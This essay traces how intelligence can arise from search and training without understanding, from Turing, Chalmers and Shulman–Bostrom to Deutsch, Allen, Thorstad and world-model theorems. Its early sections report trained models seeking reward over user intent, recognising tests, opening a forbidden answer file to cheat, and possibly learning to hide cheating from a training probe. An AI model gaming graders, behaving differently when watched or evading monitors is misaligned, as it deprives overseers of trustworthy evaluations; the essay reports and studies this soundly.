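Thompson and Layzell stopped their circuits from relying on the quirks of one chip by testing them on four. Varied training may not help language models in the same way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that if the amount of computing stays fixed, more varied training favours strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work across many environments.

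A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model gets 1,000 training updates, and each update in which a habit raises the score increases the odds of that habit by 1 percent. One habit helps with a single kind of task. Another, working out what the grader rewards, helps with every kind but starts out 1,000 times rarer.

If all the training uses one kind of task, every update reinforces both the specialised habit and the habit of guessing what the grader wants, so the specialised one stays 1,000 times as common. If the training covers 100 kinds of tasks equally, only ten updates reinforce the specialised habit, and its odds rise by about 10 percent. The odds of guessing what the grader wants rise about 21,000-fold, so guessing ends up roughly 19 times as common as the specialised habit.

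An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model. With enough variety in the training, reward-seeking could dominate by the end, however rare it was at first.

Trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it succeeds just as often when the grader is accurate. Reward-seeking has an advantage on tasks where the grader is wrong, so the prediction is most worrying for developers who add many new tasks quickly without checking how they are graded. Thompson's four chips had different quirks, but every training task for a language model has a grader, and adding more tasks doesn't remove that shared feature.

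### Broader testing or looking inside

Developers who want to catch unnoticed changes can test more kinds of behaviour, or they can examine the network itself.

Broader testing has worked better so far, and it can lead directly to a fix. In June 2026 OpenAI's researchers added a small amount of training for traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being to their usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of honesty, flattery and cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on cheating and deception. This resembles adding fertility to the breeding index, with the advantage that improving one good trait seems to improve others too.

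Unlike cows, AI models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of safety tests. A reward-seeking model could do well on all 53 tests by giving the answers it expects a grader to like. Højmark and colleagues report similar behavior in gpt-5.5. When told in a prompt that the grader and the user preferred different coding styles, the model treated this as a test and followed the user. The researchers had changed the models' beliefs through training partly to avoid this problem. Their study shows that a clever test can reveal what a model is aiming at without anyone looking inside it, but they had to suspect reward-seeking before they could design one.

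Looking inside a model could reveal that it behaves well only because it expects to be graded. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth) describes an experiment that the company Goodfire published in November 2026. Researchers gave models mathematical puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training rewarded only right answers, and the models learned to look in the file almost every time. Goodfire then used a *probe*, a small program that recognises patterns of activity inside a network, to detect signs of cheating and penalise them during training. The company says this sharply reduced the cheating.

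The models were about one three-hundredth the size of leading ones, so the method may not work as well on leading models. A more basic risk is that training a network against a probe makes the probe's reading part of the score, so Goodhart's law applies to it. The network might stop cheating, or it might come to represent cheating in a way the probe does not detect. As a precaution, developers could keep a second probe out of the training and use it only as a check.

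Probes also share the main weakness of tests: they can miss an unexpected change, because they detect only what their makers trained them to recognise. But researchers can compare a whole network before and after training without choosing a trait first, much as Ma's team scanned the whole Holstein genome. Soubki and colleagues did something close to this with a catalogue of 32,768 internal features of a small model. They ranked features by how strongly they correlated with reward before training and followed 15 of them. Features with a positive correlation mostly became more active during training, and those with a negative correlation mostly became less active. To keep the measurements comparable, the researchers had to freeze the layers they measured, which would be impractical in ordinary training.

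*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Developers could use this to decide what to test before any harm occurs. Neither method yet reveals what most of the changing features mean. Someone still has to read the text that activates a feature and decide whether an increase matters, just as geneticists had to work out which of the altered regions in the Holstein genome affected fertility.

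## Arguments from these precedents to greater machine intelligence

Alan Turing expected people to build intelligent machines without understanding what went on inside them. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write, by hand, a program that could pass for a person in conversation. As a faster method, he proposed writing a simpler program that imitated a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then teaching it. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent.

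Turing did not expect the first child program to be good. An experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, likening changes in the program to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. But he hoped it would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it. Under his plan, search could produce an intelligent machine without a theory of intelligence, and any causal knowledge would save some trials.

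Turing also noticed that a pupil can learn little from rewards and punishments alone, because the amount of information they convey cannot exceed the number given. DeepSeek's R1-Zero could learn from little more than right-or-wrong marks because it had already learned from a huge amount of text.

In *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a machine could outplay its designer even if it does only what it was built to do. The designer doesn't have to supply the good moves, because the machine can try moves at random and keep those that win. A commentary printed with Ashby (1956) explains that it is easy to generate moves but hard to select the right ones, so a program that does the selecting can show more intelligence than the person who wrote it.

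Designers can build a strong chess program without knowing what a good move looks like. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with the rules and random play, learned by playing against itself, and beat one of the strongest chess programs of the time. Its designers needed to know only how to run the training and who had won each game. General intelligence has no comparable rule for deciding who has won, so designers have to choose tests to stand in for one.

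### Chalmers's two arguments

The philosopher David Chalmers turned these hopes into explicit arguments. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. He judges intelligence by behaviour, which sets aside whether the machine is conscious. His evolutionary argument runs roughly as follows:

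1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution could do this, people can do it too, probably within centuries.
3. So people will build AI, unless a disaster or a decision not to build it gets in the way.

The second premise relies on the idea that if evolution could produce intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. Chalmers notes that opponents could reply that evolution had supernatural help, followed a history too complicated for anyone to reproduce, or needed an enormous amount of luck. He therefore suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to the first premise. This makes the second premise safer, but anyone who suspects that humans arose by a fluke can now reject the first.

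The first premise is enough to show that intelligence can come from a process that understands nothing, even if that process was very lucky. Luck matters only for judging how easily people could do the same.

Chalmers's other argument concerns going beyond human intelligence:

1. If people build AI, they will do it by an *extendible method*, one that they can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems.
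2. They will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will produce AI+.

The second and third steps follow from the definition of an extendible method, so the argument depends on the first. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't produce a genius by getting better at reproduction. Copying a brain in a computer may not be extendible either, because a more exact copy is not a more intelligent one. Chalmers expected machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, since people could improve the algorithm or run it for longer. He also thought that even if copied brains came first, they would help people find an extendible method.

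An opponent could reply that humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence, that they are at a local optimum with no easy way up, or that they happen to be able to create intelligence only up to their own level. Chalmers found these suggestions implausible but did not claim to have refuted them. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached a ceiling. He also argued that a mind could change in an enormous number of directions, and that designers can jump to a very different design instead of only making small improvements to the current one. Having so many directions helps a blind search less than he implies because, as Fisher showed, it also makes a random change less likely to be an improvement. It helps more when the designer can compute a gradient.

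Since 2010, builders have extended one basic method a very long way by training larger networks on more data and adding rewards for right answers. They did not need a theory of intelligence to do this. Their progress supports Chalmers's first step, except perhaps for the word "easily". Scaling laws imply that each further cut in a network's prediction error takes much more computation than the last, and the progress so far required chips and electricity as well as ideas.

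Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the page *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI* for readers of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, they answer the objection that nobody can build superhuman AI without understanding intelligence. They point out that natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding. Gradient descent doesn't require its users to understand intelligence either, and they have already made a lot of progress with it. These two counterexamples refute the claim that understanding is always necessary, but they don't show how much further gradient descent can go.

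In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could understand intelligence in principle. Much the same genes that gave people brains for chipping handaxes also let them design nuclear reactors, so some common principles must be at work. People also know exactly how Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, chose its moves. In their view, people can make an AI more intelligent without understanding intelligence, but would need that understanding to make a superhuman AI safe. The cases of flattery and cheating in trained models partly support this distinction, since the models' abilities rose while other behaviour changed unnoticed.

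### What people can infer from having evolved

The weak point in the evolutionary argument is that human intelligence may have evolved by luck, and it is hard for people to judge how much luck was involved. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Anyone able to consider the question would still live on a planet where it had evolved. They call this an *observation selection effect*.

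Shulman's slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compare intelligence with sonar. Bats have sonar, and people could easily have found themselves on a planet without it, so it probably isn't extremely hard to evolve. The same inference doesn't work for intelligence, because people could not have found themselves on a planet without it.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Suppose intelligence arises on every planet with life according to one theory, and on one in a billion according to another. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers who exist. Both theories imply that every such observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so human existence favours neither. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should also favour theories on which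 more observers like them exist. Someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely should then consider the first a billion times as likely as the second.

The self-indication assumption would rescue the evolutionary argument with almost no biological evidence. Another strange result is that someone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like them would have to become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that counts even without the assumption.

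Their best evidence is *convergent evolution*, in which separate lines of descent arrive at the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently. So did crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago. Humans would have existed whether or not octopuses were clever, so the selection effect doesn't explain octopus intelligence. Evolving a crow's or an octopus's brain from a worm's nervous system therefore doesn't seem extraordinarily hard.

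This evidence doesn't rule out luck at earlier or later stages of evolution. Nervous systems of the kind these animals share may have been extremely unlikely to evolve, or the worm may have had some obscure feature that made later brains possible. Only one surviving species has gone from a crow's level of intelligence to a human's. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this may be because the first species to reach human intelligence took over the niche and wiped out its rivals. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never develop into something like a human's, just as a chess program can't develop into a scientist.

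The date at which humans appeared gives another clue. Call an evolutionary step hard if it would usually take much longer than the whole time for which a planet supports life. On the rare planets where a hard step does happen in time, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in that period. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a row, they therefore fall like *n* points scattered at random over the period. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Earth should stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion. The chance that all *n* points fall that early is

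(4.5 / 5.6)ⁿ

which gives these results:

| Hard steps, *n* | Chance of finishing as early as humans did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | about 3 in 10 billion |

So there were probably only a few hard steps, and probably no more than one of them came in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. But we can't tell from the calculation how hard each step was, because on planets where a step happened in time, one that takes ten billion years on average looks the same as one that takes ten trillion.

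Together, the octopuses and the dates rule out many, but not all, of the ways the evolution of intelligence could have been nearly impossible, especially in the later stages that matter most to AI designers.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Even if evolution was not especially lucky, it ran a very large search. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power people would need to repeat it. They counted about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time and generously gave each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly. Adding a factor of ten for all other animals gives 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations for each second of its life. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need to perform

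10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

Their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the neuron model is, although the model they describe that needs the least computation gives about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶. A million modern AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, would supply 10²¹.

People could make artificial evolution more efficient than natural evolution in many ways. Natural evolution did not select specifically for intelligence, and much of it involved other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding such waste would reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude or 25, so they doubted that anyone could rely on artificial evolution alone.

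Neural networks avoided this problem. DeepMind's Chinchilla took roughly 6 × 10²³ operations to train, while a year at 10³⁷ operations per second comes to 3 × 10⁴⁴. Chinchilla was well short of human-level intelligence, but later networks could use many thousands of times as much computation and still use only a tiny fraction of that total.

Gradients are part of the reason that training a language model takes less computation than evolution did. The other part is the training text, which people wrote with brains that evolution had already produced. The success of language models is therefore evidence that nobody has to repeat evolution while its results are available to learn from, but not that a blind search starting from nothing could find intelligence with little computation.

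### Deutsch and the missing philosophy

The British physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thought this effort was misdirected. In an essay posted by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he accepted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be possible, because a computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain, but he saw no progress towards it in sixty years. He argued that people are distinguished by their ability to create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising the guesses, and that programmers won't know what an AGI program has to do until philosophers explain how this ability works. He compared training a machine with rewards and punishments to treating infections by balancing the four humours.

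Deutsch's argument is strongest when applied to the score that guides a search. He holds that creativity is different in kind from what other programs do, so a better chatbot is no closer to having it. If he is right, a search that rewards better answers is like turning the dials of Simon's safe without any clicks. The answers could improve for decades without bringing anyone nearer to creativity, and nobody would know how to write a test that rewarded progress towards it.

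However, a later part of the same essay weakens the conclusion. Humans have this ability and apes don't, so Deutsch infers that the information for it must lie in the few genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees. He thinks that only one idea may be missing. But natural selection found that idea without philosophy, so a philosophical advance can't be strictly necessary. Deutsch would have to argue that people have no practical way to find the idea by search.

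AI has since produced mathematics that its builders did not know how to produce. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that, among *n* points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than *n*. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model refuted this by using results from algebraic number theory to construct sets of points with about *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is around 10⁻³⁸. That excess would be too small to notice in any set of points a person could draw, but it makes the conjecture false. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

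In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many variables and rules, in which each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists assume, the proof means that no efficient method can distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. It follows that, for many practical problems, no efficient method can give even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

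These proofs are hard to reconcile with the view that programs trained on text and rewards get no nearer to creativity. No advance in the philosophy of knowledge came first. But mathematics suits such training, because a computer can check a proof, and people had chosen both problems. Deutsch puts a lot of weight on that choice. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he now says that human thinking is mainly about choosing one's motivations. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a September 2025 meeting at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed quantum gravity with Deutsch. Deutsch said he would be convinced if a future model solved that problem and could explain why it had picked it and how it had solved it.

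No model has met that standard for being the same kind of thinker as a person. But a machine doesn't have to meet it to become much more capable at problems that people choose.

### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave a more practical reason for doubt. In 2011, he and Mark Greaves disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machines would far surpass human intelligence by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* outlines their argument that faster computers are not enough, because human-level AI also needs the right software. To get it, people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Science would have to accelerate massively to reach that detailed understanding by 2045.

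Allen did not expect one, because of what he called the *complexity brake*. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become, so each discovery about the brain tends to create more work. This describes much of biology reasonably well. Even the oil content of a maize kernel depends on dozens of genes, and the brain is much more complicated.

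Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had ignored the arguments in his books. One was that the brain's design can't be as complicated as the finished brain, because the genome that specifies it holds only tens of millions of bytes once repetition is removed. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every connection in the brain needs its own explanation. It is less helpful to someone trying to understand the finished brain, since a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand. The program that trains a neural network is also short compared with the billions of parameters it produces.

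Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. This would avoid the complexity brake, but it would only produce a copy. Chalmers noted that a copying method is not clearly extendible, so someone who wanted a better mind would still need a separate way to improve the copy.

AI developers built systems from scratch without a detailed theory of the brain, and training supplied the details that nobody could have written down. Aaronson (2026), in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, reports that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science by August 2026. One of them concerned what happens when players repeat a quantum game many times in parallel. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls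 that the couple of years he spent on that subject as a graduate student led to some of his proudest work.

The complexity brake may well slow the growth of understanding, but Allen also assumed that machine intelligence required that understanding first. The brake now applies to neural networks too. Researchers have explained only a few of their mechanisms, while the networks have kept getting more capable.

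### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Deutsch and Allen doubted that people could get to human-level AI without more understanding. The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to assume they can, but questions whether AI would then go on to design ever more intelligent systems. Chalmers had argued that AI+ would be better than people at designing AI, so it would design something more intelligent still, which would do the same in turn. His argument depends on what he called a *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

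Chalmers acknowledged that returns might diminish. If each generation improves on the last by 10 percent, the forty-ninth is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. But if the gains start at 10 percent and halve with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that rapid growth seldom lasts. A well-known 1960 model, fitted to past growth, implied that the world's population would become infinite in November 2026. That month has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to show that growth will continue until machines are hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people, and Thorstad thinks a claim this strong needs much better evidence than anyone has offered.

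His best evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easily fooled fish near the surface are caught first, leaving the deeper, warier ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen, so companies needed far more labour and money to keep up the pace.

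Whether AI could escape this depends on whether the amount of research AI can do grows faster than the amount each advance requires. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and systems that are twice as capable get twice as much done in the same time. If each doubling of capability requires one and a half times as much work as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long, and growth speeds up. If each doubling requires three times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long, and growth slows down.

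The figures for chips can support either side. Forty-three years of doubling every two years makes about 21 doublings, so an eighteenfold fall in productivity means that each doubling was only about 14 percent harder than the last. That would be low enough for acceleration if doubling the transistors on a chip doubled an AI's ability to do research, but scaling laws suggest that it does much less. Treating computing power as intelligence also implies that machines became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and Thorstad asks what that could mean.

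The mathematical results of 2026 do little to settle this. They show that AI's abilities grew quickly for a time, as population did, but Thorstad objects to assuming that such growth will last. Google DeepMind did not find a significant speed-up in its own research, which is mild evidence for his view, though people were still contributing to most of that work. But his argument does not support the idea that improvement requires understanding. Drug companies and chip makers ran into diminishing returns while their understanding was growing, and slower progress would still lead to more intelligent machines.

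### Whether the product understands

All these arguments concern what a machine's builders know. The machine itself may acquire knowledge that they never put in, just as people have acquired some knowledge of natural selection, the mindless process that produced them.

Ashby tried to prove a result of this kind in the *good regulator theorem*, which he and Roger Conant published in 1970. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, find that the theorem proves much less than its usual summary, that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a controller that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible must always respond to a given situation in the same way. A device that did the same thing in every situation would meet this condition without having a model of anything.

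Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger theorem. They define a world model as a table of the probability that each action, in each situation, will lead to each possible next situation. Their agent chooses actions to meet a given goal, which may consist of up to *n* smaller goals to meet in order. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, so δ is 0 if it must match that agent and 1 if it may always fail.

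They show that anyone who can watch such an agent choose between goals can work out the table. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30 percent of tries, and someone offers a robot two ways to succeed. It can press a left-hand button and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten tries, or press a right-hand button and then have the door open more than *k* times. If *k* is 3, a competent robot presses left, because the chance of three openings or fewer is 65 percent. If *k* is 2, it presses right, because the chance of two openings or fewer is only 38 percent. An observer can infer from this switch that the door opens about three times in ten. Similar choices give the probabilities for every other action and situation.

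For a transition with a true probability of P, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, with δ = 0.1, this comes to 0.23 when *n* is 10 and 0.07 when *n* is 100. An agent that can meet longer series of goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. Even if an agent does only a tenth as well as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) on series of 1,000 goals, its model must be accurate to within 0.07. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, an agent with δ = 0.1 and *n* = 100 could misjudge the probability of that event by a factor of more than five.

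The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent came to be. Even if someone trained it purely by keeping whatever scored best, it would contain a world model, whether or not they wanted one or knew it was there. But the proof assumes a world with finitely many situations and fixed rules, where the agent can see everything and get from any situation to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything or that act partly at random, and to some less general agents.

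But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model. It only has to pick the best action, which it can do without information about how likely any outcome is. So even a high score on a single kind of short task is poor evidence of a world model.

The team trained agents in an artificial world with 20 situations and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the team could still recover a fairly accurate table from their choices. The table's average error was smaller for agents that could manage more steps, and it fell at about the rate the theorem predicts.

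Having such a table may or may not amount to understanding. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that researchers use "world model" for many different things, including programs that generate video. In the sense used here, a world model meets part of the standard for a causal model, because it predicts the results of actions, including sequences the agent has never tried. But it may still leave out which of two things causes the other. For example, an agent that always sees a lamp and a light sensor come on together can meet its goals without knowing that the lamp triggers the sensor, until someone covers the lamp. In earlier work, Richens and Tom Everitt found that agents need this kind of causal knowledge to adapt when their surroundings change. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan, and Richens and colleagues decline to draw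 conclusions about what the agent knows.

If people can infer a model from an agent's choices, they can learn from an agent they don't understand. So far the method has worked only in very small worlds, but mathematicians are doing something similar by hand. Quanta Magazine describes a mathematical object, found with the help of AI, that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Mathematicians are confident that the new result is correct because a computer has checked the proof, but they have only just begun to work out why it is true.
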